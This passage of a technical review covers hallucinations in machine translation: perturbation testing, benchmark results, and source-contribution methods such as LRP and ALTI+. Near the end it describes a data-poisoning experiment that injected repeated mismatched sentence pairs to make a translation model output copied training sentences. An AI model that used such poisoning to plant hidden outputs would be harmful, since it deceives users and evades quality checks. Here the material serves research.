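5. Retry server errors up to a fixed number of times. Do not retry refusals, blank outputs or bad translations.
6. For each altered sentence that fails, collect 20 more outputs from it and 20 from its original. Report these separately, without the first failure, since that failure is the reason for repeating the sentence.
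7. Repeat part of the test with at least one other prompt, and report any change in the ranking of the models.

The date of a test matters because companies can change a service without changing its name. Bansal and colleagues ran the same test on Google Translate in three different years. Its chrF++ score, which measures overlap in characters and words, was 57.5 for Somali to English in 2023, 37.1 in 2025 and 59.4 in 2026. If a perturbation test translated the original sentences before such a change and the altered sentences after it, the results could not separate the effect of the perturbation from the effect of the change.

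The 20 extra outputs show whether a failure is repeatable, but they cannot show that it is very rare. If none of the 20 fails, the true chance of failure could still be as high as 14% (one-sided 95% limit). Translating more sentences is a better use of the budget for estimating the overall rate.

Setting the temperature to 0 removes deliberate randomness, but commercial services can still give slightly different outputs for identical requests. Testers should keep the control even at that setting, though a small sample may be enough.

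### The 2023 results for ChatGPT and GPT-4

In the preprint, Guerreiro and colleagues reported that ChatGPT's average hallucination rate was 0.059% in low-resource languages (about 5 hallucinations), 0.183% in mid-resource languages (about 42) and zero in high-resource languages.

The four encoder-decoder models showed the opposite pattern, hallucinating more in low-resource languages than in mid-resource ones. If ChatGPT's outputs were independent and its true rate were the same at both resource levels, chance would produce such an uneven split only about 1% of the time. But a few languages could account for much of the difference. ChatGPT hallucinated in ten of the 19 mid-resource languages, and the median language had one hallucination, so the other 41 were in nine languages.

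The resource levels may also suit ChatGPT poorly, because they count sentences translated to or from English, whereas a language model learns mostly from ordinary text. The scoring rule could contribute too, as it may have missed more of ChatGPT's failures in the low-resource group. All seven low-resource languages use the Latin alphabet, while many of the mid-resource ones, such as Bengali and Hebrew, do not. If the model answers in English, its output may share enough names and word pieces with a Welsh reference to score above 3, but it will share almost nothing with a Bengali one.

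ChatGPT produced 47 hallucinations, compared with 54 for the smallest M2M-100 model and 29 for the largest, although random sampling put ChatGPT at a disadvantage. ChatGPT also failed in different ways from the M2M-100 models. It often translated into the wrong language, wrote far too much or refused to translate, and it produced no oscillatory hallucinations under perturbation.

The journal version added tests of GPT-4. Guerreiro and colleagues found that it hallucinated less in low-resource languages, and in fewer languages, than any other model they tested. Like ChatGPT, it did worse in mid-resource languages than in low-resource ones. On the WMT 2022 data, GPT-4 produced no hallucinations in any language pair, while ChatGPT did worse than the translation models in some pairs. One ChatGPT reply was an apology that its "language module" could not translate English into Russian.

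These results come from models that OpenAI offered between March and June 2023, so they are mainly of historical interest. *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, Peters and Martins, and Bansal and colleagues cover later models, but none counts hallucinations under perturbation.

### How much typing errors lower average quality

Peters and Martins translated the 1,012 devtest sentences of FLORES-200, a later version of FLORES-101, between English and each of German, French, Korean and Portuguese. They introduced four kinds of typing error: swapping two neighbouring letters, deleting a letter, doubling a letter, and replacing a letter with one from a nearby key. For Korean, they first split each written syllable into the letters people type. Each test altered between 10% and 100% of the words.

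They compared four kinds of system. The OPUS models are small encoder-decoders with 74 to 235 million parameters, and each translates a single language pair. They used the 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB. Tower is a 7-billion-parameter language model trained further for translation, and GPT-3.5 is the model family behind the original ChatGPT.

To summarize each result, they fitted a straight line to the loss in COMET score:

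change in COMET = slope × share of words altered

A slope of −70 means the system would lose 70 points if every word contained an error, and about 7 if one word in ten did.

| System | Clean score, English to French | Swapped letters | Deleted letter | Doubled letter | Nearby key | Swapped letters, Korean to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 87.7 | −71.0 | −64.3 | −47.4 | −73.4 | −50.0 |
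| NLLB | 88.1 | −21.8 | −21.6 | −3.6 | −25.1 | −22.9 |
| Tower | 88.8 | −18.7 | −18.6 | −2.9 | −27.1 | −26.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.8 | −4.5 | −7.3 | −1.3 | −8.2 | −20.9 |

When translating from English to French, the four systems score within about a point of each other on clean text, but swapped letters lower the OPUS model's score about sixteen times as much as GPT-3.5's. Scores on clean text are therefore a poor guide to robustness. GPT-3.5's advantage mostly disappears when the source is Korean, which is a reason to test source languages other than English.

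Size and training on many languages do not fully explain these differences. Peters and Martins also tested the 1.2-billion-parameter M2M-100 model on English-to-French translation, and swapped letters hurt it nearly as much as they hurt OPUS. An NLLB model of similar size did about as well as the larger NLLB. This is further evidence that hallucination rates for M2M-100 may not apply to later multilingual models.

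Typing errors also split words into more tokens. Nearby-key errors in English raised the average number of tokens per word from 1.25 to 2.71 for OPUS and from 1.24 to 2.23 for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 did much better even though its input was also split into more tokens.

#### Why a small average loss can hide hallucinations

GPT-3.5's slope of −4.5 for English to French predicts a loss of about 0.45 points when a tenth of the words have swapped letters. Suppose a good translation scores 89 and a detached hallucination scores 40. Nine hallucinations in the 1,012 sentences would lower the average by

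9 × 49 / 1,012 = 0.44 points

which is almost the whole loss. If there were no hallucinations and every translation became very slightly worse, the average could fall by the same amount. At ChatGPT's overall rate in the 2023 preprint, about 1.3 hallucinations per 1,000 outputs, hallucinations would lower the average by only 0.06 points, so an average score would hardly reveal them.

The slope is also an imperfect guide to the effect of small changes. Peters and Martins fitted it to sentences with up to 100% of their words altered, so the actual loss at 10% may not fall on the fitted line. In a typical FLORES sentence, 10% means about two misspelled words, which is close to a normal perturbation test.

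Fluency does not help distinguish the two cases. As more letters were swapped in the French sources, NLLB and GPT-3.5 kept producing fluent English, but their translations became less accurate. A tester could reuse this design, record each sentence's score, and count how many scores drop sharply when 10% of the words contain an error.

### HalloMTBench and its very high rates

*Challenging Multilingual LLMs* introduced the HalloMTBench test set in 2025. In its main test, GPT-4o-mini hallucinated on 33.19% of the sentences, the lowest rate among 17 language models. Most of the others were below about 58%, but the translation model Seed-X-PPO-7B reached 83.99%. These rates are hundreds of times higher than those for ChatGPT under perturbation because of how the researchers chose the sentences.

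The test set began with 370,000 randomly chosen English sentences for each of 11 target languages: Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese. The sentences came from WMT 2024 material and HPLT, a large collection of web text. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-Max translated all of them at temperature 0, which produced about 16 million outputs. Three other language models judged every output, and professional linguists reviewed those that at least two of the three flagged as hallucinations. The linguists confirmed and labelled the 5,435 hallucinations that make up the final test set.

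The four models hallucinated in an estimated one output in 3,000, roughly, on this mixture of text. This estimate would be too low if the judges missed many cases. The researchers report 93.68% to 100% agreement between the judges and people, but high agreement doesn't guarantee that the judges catch most cases of something this rare.

All 17 models then translated the source sentences of those 5,435 hallucinations, so at least one capable model had already hallucinated on each sentence. A perturbation test starts instead with sentences that the models translate well. GPT-4o-mini illustrates the difference because it was one of the four models that translated the full collection. Its 33.19% failure rate on the test set corresponds to about 1,800 failures. Since the test set already includes every failure of GPT-4o-mini that the researchers caught, this suggests roughly 1,800 failures in 4.07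 million sentences, a rate of 0.04%.

The ranking also needs careful interpretation. A model that produced many of the 5,435 hallucinations is tested again on the sentences it translated worst. Claude 3.7 Sonnet (33.53%) and GPT-4o (33.61%), which came second and third, were also two of the three judges. They may be good translators, but a judge can miss the same errors a translator makes, especially when they are the same model. Having people relabel a sample of outputs from every model would help settle this.

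HalloMTBench is more useful for studying the types of hallucination models produce. Wrong-language outputs made up 69.2% of GPT-4o-mini's hallucinations and 66.8% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's, while 68.8% of Qwen3-Max's were additions. In one addition, a sentence about getting a Sky television box for upstairs became a Chinese sentence about buying the box on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site. The rest of the translation was correct, so it would probably score well above 3 spBLEU. The two-part rule would miss most hallucinations like this, so a model that tends to add details would look safer than one that tends to answer in the wrong language.

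The totals also varied by language, from 51 for Chinese to 1,025 for Portuguese, with about 1.5 million outputs for each. Every language had its own random sample of sentences, so differences in text difficulty may explain part of the variation. All 11 languages are widely used and have plenty of training text, so the test set gives little indication of what happens in languages with little training text.

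### Dinka, Kanuri and Nigerian Fulfulde

Bansal and colleagues tested such languages with the 2,100 test sentences of TICO-19. They compared Google Translate and Microsoft Translator with GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. Dinka (spoken in South Sudan), Kanuri (spoken around Lake Chad) and Nigerian Fulfulde caused the most trouble.

The table shows how often three of the models refused or returned nothing. A dash means that Bansal and colleagues list no such failures.

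| Direction | Claude Haiku 4.5: refused | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: blank | GPT-4o: refused or blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Dinka | 45% | 55% | 24% |
| English to Kanuri | 37% | 79% | 9% |
| English to Fulfulde | 4% | 4% | – |
| Dinka to English | 62% | – | 15% |
| Kanuri to English | 35% | – | 7% |
| Fulfulde to English | 18% | – | 4% |

Claude often responded that its Dinka was not good enough for reliable translation. This is much safer than a fluent but invented translation. GPT-4o, for example, translated the Fulfulde for "since you have a fever" as "Prepare your mat, we are about to pray." Gemini turned a Dinka sentence about protective clothing into a false statement that the World Health Organization had not yet approved masks for preventing the spread of COVID-19.

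Counting refusals as hallucinations would penalize Claude for refusing sentences it can't translate, but counting them as safe outputs would let a model get a perfect rate by refusing everything. Testers should report the refusal rate alongside the hallucination rate for the sentences the model translated.

Bansal and colleagues found that the Dinka and Kanuri outputs for doctor-patient conversations were often entirely invented, but they did not calculate a hallucination rate. In their small human evaluation, four people read the same 42 Dinka-English translations from Gemini, and each gave between 16 and 25 of them the lowest score, which covers misleading mistranslations as well as hallucinations. For Hindi, no rater gave the lowest score to more than one of the 42 translations.

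OpenAI's content filters also complicate the results. They blocked 28% of GPT-5.4's translations from Dinka into English and 34% of GPT-5.4-mini's. They also blocked 27 to 28% of translations from Lingala, a major language of central Africa, for all three GPT models. Bansal and colleagues could not tell whether the models had invented hateful text or the filters had wrongly flagged harmless text. Because the filters may have hidden hallucinations, blocked outputs need their own category.

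Larger models did not always do better. When asked for Kurmanji, a variety of Kurdish, GPT-5.4 and Gemini wrote Sorani, another variety with a different script, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini wrote Kurmanji. A perturbation test would miss this failure because the original translations would not pass the first threshold, so the language pair would have no candidates.

The same would happen for English to Dinka, where even the best system, Google Translate, scored only 4.5 BLEU. For pairs like these, testers should measure hallucinations and refusals on unaltered text first and add typos only once the model can translate enough of the original sentences.

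## Finding out whether the model stopped using the source

When a typo turns a good translation into a sentence about something else, the output alone doesn't show that the model stopped using the source. The encoder-decoder models in these tests used beam search, which always gives the same output for the same input, so the typo must have caused the change. A model that ignored its source completely would have produced the same text before and after the typo.

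The unrelated sentence could still have several causes. The decoder may have followed its own opening words and given the source little weight. It may have depended on one or two source tokens and made little use of the others. Or the damaged token may have distorted the encoder's representation of the whole sentence, so the decoder relied heavily on the source but got the wrong information from it. To tell these causes apart, researchers estimate the source contribution, which is the share of each prediction that comes from the source rather than from the words already written (the target prefix).

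### Layerwise relevance propagation

Layerwise relevance propagation (LRP) traces a model's score for the next token back through the network one layer at a time. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) adapted the method from image recognition to Transformer translation models in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*.

Each neuron passes its relevance back to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each one contributed. The total stays constant, so the contributions of all the input tokens add up to the original score. If that score is set to 1, then at every step t

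sum of Rₜ(xᵢ) over all source tokens + sum of Rₜ(yⱼ) over all earlier output tokens = 1

Here Rₜ(xᵢ) is the contribution of source token i to output token t, and Rₜ(yⱼ) is the contribution of an earlier output token j. The first output token has no earlier output tokens, so its source contribution is always 1.

Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 0.6 and three inputs, which change its value by +3, +1 and −2. Voita and colleagues count only positive contributions, so the first input receives 0.6 × 3/4 = 0.45, the second 0.15 and the third nothing. They chose this version because the heatmaps looked unreasonable when they also counted negative contributions, so the shares depend partly on their judgement of what a reasonable heatmap looks like.

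### A small example

In this invented example, a system translates "Die Brücke ist geschlossen" correctly as "The bridge is closed". When the last German word has a typo, it writes "Our staff were friendly". Each row gives the contributions to one output word.

| Output word | Die | Brücke | ist | geschlossen | Prefix | Source total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.00 |
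| bridge | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| is | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| closed | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Our | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| staff | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| were | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| friendly | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The average source contribution is 0.74 for the correct translation and 0.81 for the hallucination, so by this measure the hallucination depends more on the source. But most of its source contribution comes from "Die" ("the"), and the pattern of contributions hardly changes from one word to the next.

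Xu and colleagues use two measures that capture this difference. One is the share of source tokens with a high contribution. At each step, they divide each token's contribution by the source total. They then average the results over the steps and multiply by the number of source tokens, so an average token scores 1. In the correct translation, the four source tokens score 0.90, 1.15, 0.95 and 0.99. In the hallucination, they score 2.90, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.30. With a threshold of 0.8, the share of high-contribution tokens is 100% in the correct translation and 25% in the hallucination.

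The other measure is staticity, the cosine similarity between the source contributions at neighbouring steps. It averages 0.45 for the correct translation and 0.999 for the hallucination. Xu and colleagues also calculate it after averaging the source contributions over groups of several output tokens.

### ALTI+

ALTI+, which Ferrando and colleagues introduced, works forwards through the network. In each layer, the vector for a token is approximately a sum of parts, one from each token that fed into it. A part counts for more if it is close to the finished vector. If y is the finished vector, Tⱼ is the part from token j, and distances are sums of absolute differences, then

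contribution of j = max(0, |y| − |y − Tⱼ|) / (the same quantity summed over all parts)

For example, let y = (5, 1) be the sum of (4, 0) from the source and (1, 1) from the prefix. The size of y is 6, and its distance is 2 from the source part and 4 from the prefix part. The source's score is 6 − 2 = 4 and the prefix's is 6 − 4 = 2, so their contributions are 67% and 33%.

ALTI+ then combines the layers. The vectors for earlier output words already contain some information from the source, because lower decoder layers put it there. If every decoder layer takes a share s directly from the source and the rest from the prefix, the total source contribution after L layers is

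1 − (1 − s)ᴸ

With s = 0.2, this is 20% after one layer, 49% after three and 93% after twelve.

ALTI+ estimates how much the source contributed to the decoder's last vector. It doesn't cover the next step, which turns that vector into word probabilities, so it can't show why the model chose one word over another. LRP starts from the score of the chosen word, so the two methods measure slightly different things and can disagree.

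Both are meant to improve on attention weights, the numbers a decoder uses to mix information from the source tokens. A large weight can be misleading, because Ferrando and colleagues found that decoders often put much of their attention on the marker at the end of the source, which adds almost nothing to the result. The more attention this marker received, the more of the information came from the prefix. Attention focused on one source token can therefore be a sign that the source contributes little.

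### Three hypotheses about hallucinations

Xu and colleagues used LRP to test three hypotheses on their 2,200 English-to-Chinese hallucinations under perturbation. They compared each hallucination with the good translation of the original sentence, examining at most the first 15 tokens of each output.

They first tested whether the source contributes less in total when a model hallucinates, and found that its contribution was about 0.1 higher in the hallucinations than in the good translations. The end-of-sentence marker made up 10.8% of the source contribution in the hallucinations and 11.2% in the good translations, although some researchers had suspected that hallucinating models depend on the marker.

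The data supported the other two hypotheses, that the model relies on only a few source tokens and that this pattern stays the same as the output grows. The table gives the difference between hallucinations and good translations in standard deviations. Xu and colleagues separated repetitive hallucinations from more fluent ones.

| Measure | LRP, repetitive | LRP, fluent | Attention, repetitive | Attention, fluent |
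|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of source tokens with a high contribution | −1.05 | −1.13 | −1.03 | +0.51 |
| Staticity | +3.16 | +2.16 | +1.92 | −1.10 |

The difference in staticity is very large for both kinds of hallucination. The difference in the share of high-contribution tokens is probably overstated, because the threshold was chosen to maximize it. Attention weights showed the opposite pattern for fluent hallucinations, the outputs most likely to mislead a reader, so a tester who looked only at attention would have rejected both hypotheses for them.

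The hallucinations relied mostly on tokens near the start of the source, while the good translations relied more on those near the end. The pattern was the same for misspellings and stray capitals at random positions as for insertions, where a stray token at the start could explain it.

These results fit better with a decoder that stays fixed on a small part of the source after a typo than with one that simply stops using the source. But they are correlations. The static pattern might cause the hallucination, or it might appear whenever the output's words don't correspond to words in the source. For example, a decoder can move to "Brücke" when it writes "bridge", but the source sentence has no word that matches "staff".

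### Static attention in German-English hallucinations

Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026), in *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, found a similar pattern on unaltered text. In the labelled German-English translations from *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, attention was more concentrated in hallucinations than in correct translations (0.296 against 0.249) and moved about a third less between output tokens (0.082 against 0.124).

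In correct translations, attention moved around the source during roughly the first quarter of the output and then settled, while in hallucinations it was concentrated from the first step. If that holds for other models, a system could stop a hallucinated translation before finishing it.

How well attention identified hallucinations depended on their type. A score for how often attention returned to the same source token separated fully detached hallucinations from other translations with an AUC of 0.957. The AUC was 0.672 for strongly but not fully detached outputs and 0.508, close to guessing, for repetitive ones. Xu and colleagues found almost the reverse, with the expected attention pattern in repetitive hallucinations but not in fluent ones. The studies differ in language pair, model and cause of the hallucinations, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.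 Still, the conflict is a reason not to treat attention as a general test of source use.

The result also depends on which decoder layer is examined, and a tester who examines only the last one could miss most of the signal. With a simpler score based on concentration alone, the AUC for fully detached outputs was 0.946 in the third of the six layers, 0.750 in the last and 0.584 in the first. For repetitive outputs, the score from the last layer did worse than guessing.

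### What happens after the wrong opening words

Voita and colleagues had earlier found the opposite of Xu and colleagues' first result. They gave an English-French model a source sentence and the opening words of an unrelated French sentence, then measured what its next prediction depended on. The source contribution fell sharply, even when the unrelated opening was a single token. What remained was spread widely over the source tokens, whereas Xu and colleagues found it concentrated on a few.

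The model had not written those openings. Once a translation begins with the wrong words, a fluent continuation has to depend on them, so the experiment shows only how a model behaves after it has gone wrong. Xu and colleagues call such cases pseudo-hallucinations. The comparison also differs because a model's own translations tend to have a higher source contribution than human ones. Voita and colleagues found this with the same model and suggest the reason is that its translations are simpler.

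Experiments by Voita and colleagues show that training affects the balance. In ordinary training, a decoder always sees correct opening words, so it never learns to recover from its own mistakes. They also trained a model to improve whole translations it had generated itself. Of the models they compared, this one kept the highest source contribution after an unrelated opening. Replacing 10% of the output words with random ones during training also raised the source contribution, while doing the same to the source words lowered it.

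Training on damaged sources can make a model more robust to typos, but it may also make the model rely less on the source. A developer who adds typos to the training data should check for both effects.

### Detecting hallucinations from the pattern

Xu and colleagues then tested whether the pattern they found under perturbation also occurs in natural hallucinations. They trained a small classifier on about 1,000 outputs from perturbed and original sentences. Its inputs were staticity and the contributions of the first and last few source tokens. They tested it on natural translations that bilingual annotators had labelled, 423 from German to English and 408 from English to Chinese.

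The table shows the AUC on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Classifier | German to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, all inputs | 91.4 | 96.5 |
| LRP, without staticity | 76.6 | 80.0 |
| LRP, without token contributions | 92.7 | 96.1 |
| Attention weights, all inputs | 70.1 | 68.6 |

Staticity accounts for nearly all of the classifier's performance. Its inputs describe only how the total source contribution is divided among the source tokens, and exclude the total itself. The classifier can therefore detect most hallucinations without measuring whether the model relied more on the source or on the prefix.

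This is good evidence that hallucinations under perturbation and natural hallucinations have something in common, even if their causes differ. The German-English sentences came from EU legislation, which made the test harder because such text is unlike most of the training data. But 45% of the translations were hallucinations, which made them easier to detect. In a more realistic trial on 10,000 news sentences, nine of the classifier's 20 most confident detections were correct. When Xu and colleagues counted only translations that a LASER similarity score also flagged, eight of nine detections were correct, though it isn't known how many hallucinations this combination missed.

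The classifier sometimes missed hallucinations caused by rare words. For example, a German sentence in capital letters about the condition of goods sent for exhibition was translated as nonsense about being "EXCLUSIVE". Xu and colleagues attribute such errors to the model mistranslating a long stretch of unfamiliar tokens. The model may have processed the source in the usual way without capturing its meaning.

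Onyshchuk and colleagues similarly distinguish between failing to retrieve the right part of the source and misusing it after retrieval. Their attention score did poorly on summaries, with a balanced accuracy of 57.4%, where guessing gives 50%. They suggest that summarization models often attend to the right words but then misstate them, an error that attention cannot reveal.

### Why ALTI+ seems to disagree

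Guerreiro and colleagues used ALTI+ to find detached hallucinations in translations of unaltered text, flagging outputs with a very low source contribution. Concluding from these detections that detached hallucinations have a low source contribution would be circular, because this method would not have flagged a detached output with a high one.

Two other results avoid this problem. Guerreiro and colleagues cite tests by Dale, Voita and colleagues in which ALTI+ distinguished human-labelled detached hallucinations from other translations. Guerreiro and colleagues also compared source contributions across all outputs, not just the flagged ones. Contributions were lower for translations out of English than for translations into it, and the M2M-100 models relied least on the source when translating from English into low-resource languages.

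| Study | What went wrong | Measure | Source contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Small changes to the source | LRP | About 0.1 higher |
| Voita and colleagues | Unrelated opening words in the output | LRP | Much lower |
| Ferrando and colleagues | An unknown token added to the output's opening words | ALTI+ | Much lower |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Nothing altered | ALTI+ | Low by definition in detached hallucinations |

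Where the disturbance enters seems to matter more than the choice of method. Method cannot fully explain the disagreement, because LRP gave opposite results in the first two studies, while LRP and ALTI+ agreed in the second and third. Changing the opening words of the output makes the decoder continue from a misleading prefix, and the source contribution falls. Changing the source instead lets the decoder generate its own opening, and it may then base the whole output on a few source tokens.

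This could also explain the results for low-resource languages. Ferrando and colleagues found that the smallest M2M-100 model had a very low source contribution when translating from English into Zulu and Xhosa, but not in the other direction. They suggest that a prefix in a language the model has learned poorly acts like a disturbed prefix. If so, hallucinations in Zulu may occur because the decoder uses the source too little, while those of a strong English-Chinese model after a typo may occur because the decoder relies on too small a part of the source. Voita and colleagues found that models trained on more sentence pairs rely more on the source, which is consistent with this explanation, but nobody has tested the explanation directly.

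Some of the disagreement may also come from the use of averages. Guerreiro and colleagues use a threshold to identify extremely low source contributions, while Xu and colleagues report averages. The average could be higher in hallucinations even if a few of them had almost no source contribution. Publishing the full distribution would show whether this is the case.

The most useful next experiment would apply LRP and ALTI+ to the same hallucinations, including both natural ones and those caused by typos, in high- and low-resource pairs. It should also include a method that removes the source and observes what changes. *Grounding or Guessing?* (2025), a study of sign language translation, does this by comparing the decoder's internal vector h for each output token with the vector h₀ it gets when the video is masked:

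reliance = arccos(cosine similarity of h and h₀) / π

This measure is 0 if the vector points in the same direction with and without the video, and 0.5 if the two vectors are at right angles. A text version would mask the source sentence instead. However, an input without any source is unusual for the model, so the mask itself may cause part of the change.

### Does a shallow decoder help?

SMaLL100, a small model distilled from the largest M2M-100 model, hallucinated far less than its teacher in low-resource languages on unaltered text. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that this is partly because its decoder has three layers instead of 12 and so may have to rely more on the encoder's output. In support, they report that SMaLL100 had higher ALTI+ source contributions than the M2M-100 models, with similar values at every resource level.

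The difference in depth does not by itself explain this result. By the formula above, a 12-layer decoder reaches a total source contribution of 60% if each layer takes about 7% directly from the source, but a three-layer decoder needs about 26% per layer. If anything, having fewer layers should lower the total, so for SMaLL100 to score higher, each of its decoder layers must draw much more from the source.

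The marker for the output language is a more serious problem for the comparison. In M2M-100 the marker goes to the decoder and counts as part of the prefix, but in SMaLL100 it goes to the encoder and counts as part of the source. Ferrando and colleagues found that language markers contribute to almost every output word. Moving the marker could therefore raise the measured source contribution even if the model used the source sentence no more than before. The comparison is fair only if the calculation leaves the marker out.

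SMaLL100 also had more balanced training data and learned from a teacher, either of which could have changed its use of the source. In another of Guerreiro and colleagues' experiments, SMaLL100 retranslated sentences on which an M2M-100 model had hallucinated. It corrected detached hallucinations more often than oscillatory ones, while M2M-100 models used in the same way corrected oscillatory ones more often. We would expect this if SMaLL100 relied more on the source, but its different training could also explain it.

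The shallow-decoder hypothesis is plausible but untested. A direct test would be to train several models on the same balanced data with the same teacher, changing only the number of decoder layers, and then to change the position of the language marker in a separate experiment. Even if the hypothesis is right, a model that relies more on the source can still translate badly, as SMaLL100's weak results on Welsh showed.

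### Memorized sentences

Raunak and colleagues looked for the cause in training. They drew on a theory that models memorize unusual examples because this can make them more accurate on similar ones. They hypothesized that the sentences a translation model has memorized are the most likely to cause hallucinations when perturbed.

Each of their ten models trained on about 101,000 of the 160,000 sentence pairs. For each sentence i, they calculated

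memorization of i = average score on i of models trained with it − average score on i of models trained without it

If models trained on a sentence pair scored 0.95 on it and the others scored 0.25, its memorization value would be 0.70. A pair that every model translates well, whether trained on it or not, has a value near zero. On average, only three or four of the ten models were trained without a given pair, so individual values are rough. Raunak and colleagues ignored pairs for which there were fewer than two such models.

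In the insertion test, 51 of the 100 most memorized sentences led to hallucinations at least once, compared with one of 100 random sentences. The number rose steadily as the sample was restricted to sentences with higher memorization values. When the sample included only sentences that at least four models had not seen in training, which makes the estimates more reliable, none of the random sentences led to hallucinations.

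The memorized sentences are strange, however. One of the highest values, 0.94, is for "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam", translated as "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble". Other sentences discuss adding odd and even numbers or repeat the words "move" and "no". Such sentences might be fragile because they are repetitive or unusual, even if memorization plays no part.

To test the memorization account, researchers could add many sentences similar to the memorized ones to the training data, so that the model can learn the pattern. If the memorized sentences then became less fragile, that would support the account. This would be a better test than perturbing the same sentences in models that weren't trained on them. Those models translate the sentences badly, which is why the sentences count as memorized, so few would qualify as candidates.

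Attention was also more concentrated for memorized sentences than for random ones, with an average entropy of 1.85 against 2.70 (lower values mean that fewer tokens receive most of the attention). The last source token received 35% of the attention in memorized sentences and 25% in random ones. This resembles the pattern in hallucinations and suggests a link with Xu and colleagues' results, since they perturbed sentences from their model's training data. If a few tokens of a memorized sentence are enough to trigger its translation, the whole output could depend on those tokens. Nobody has tested this by measuring memorization and source contributions on the same sentences.

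Memorized test translations also cannot explain M2M-100's hallucinations on FLORES-101, because the model predates that test set. The hallucinations must come from memorizing different text or have some other cause.

### Outputs copied from the training data

Sometimes a hallucination is a memorized sentence. Guerreiro and colleagues found that different models repeated the same toxic text for unrelated sources, in Tamil for example. They searched the Common Crawl web text behind the models' training data and found reference translations that matched the toxic outputs exactly.

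If several unrelated source sentences produce the same output, their meanings cannot have determined its content, although some feature they share may still have triggered it. Such repetition is strong evidence about source use, and detecting it doesn't require LRP, ALTI+ or attention.

Raunak and colleagues deliberately reproduced this kind of failure by adding 21 English sentences to the German-English training data 1,000 times each, each time as the translation of a different, unrelated German sentence. The model then hallucinated on nine of 21 German sentences that were not in its training data, and eight of those nine outputs were exact copies of training sentences. From English to German, the same procedure produced only two hallucinations, both copies. The model's BLEU score on ordinary test sentences hardly changed (33.3, compared with 33.7 without the bad data), so a normal quality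 check would not have revealed the problem.

It takes little effort to look for outputs copied from the training data. Testers can list every output that a model gives for more than one source, remove the cases where the sources mean the same thing, and search for the rest in the training data if it is public. Larger M2M-100 models did not necessarily produce fewer toxic hallucinations, so cleaning the training data is a more promising remedy than enlarging the model.

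### Source use in large language models

Most large language models have only a decoder, which processes the prompt and the words already generated as one sequence. This makes a low source contribution harder to interpret. The model may be relying on its own output, but it may also be relying on the instruction or on example translations in the prompt.

*Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* (Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins, 2024) used the original ALTI method to separate these parts. The study covered Llama-2, a general language model, and Tower, which is Llama-2 trained further on multilingual text that included translated pairs. Both had 7 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five example translations followed by the sentence to translate. The language pairs were English with German and English with Russian.

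The source contributed more to translations from German into English than to those in the other direction, as in encoder-decoder models. The examples in the prompt also influenced the output, and those near the start usually contributed more than later ones. In one failure, Tower copied the translation from the first example instead of translating the source sentence. That source sentence contributed only about a quarter as much as the source side of the example. Llama-2 translated the same sentence correctly.

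Zaranis and colleagues then had a larger language model label fully detached hallucinations, and tested whether a low source contribution could identify them. For Tower, the AUC was 97.3 from German to English and 88.7 from English to Russian. For Llama-2, it was 52.3 from English to Russian, barely better than guessing. This is probably because most of Tower's hallucinations were copies of an example, while Llama-2's were not. So checking for a low source contribution detects copying from elsewhere in the prompt but can miss other hallucinations.

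We can learn little about typos from these results, because Zaranis and colleagues did not alter the sources. The prompts that Guerreiro and colleagues used for ChatGPT and GPT-4 contained no examples, so those models had none to copy. The two models that Zaranis and colleagues tested are small by the standards of 2026. The method needs so much memory that they could not test larger models and had to leave out long prompts.

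Averaging source contribution over a whole output can also miss translations that are only partly detached from the source. Vasileva and Sim note that language models often add fluent text to an otherwise faithful translation. Suppose a 30-token output contains three invented tokens with an average source contribution of 0.2, while the other 27 average 0.6. The invented tokens lower the overall average by 0.04, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation. Testers who want to catch such additions need to examine the source contribution of each token.

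None of these methods works on commercial models whose internal calculations are private, but a tester can still experiment with the source. After a typo causes a hallucination, the tester can keep the typo, replace one part of the sentence at a time with unrelated text, and translate each version several times. If the hallucination disappears only when one particular part is replaced, the model was depending on that part. If it never disappears, the model was probably following something else in the prompt or its own opening words. If the output changes each time to match the new text, the model was still using the source.
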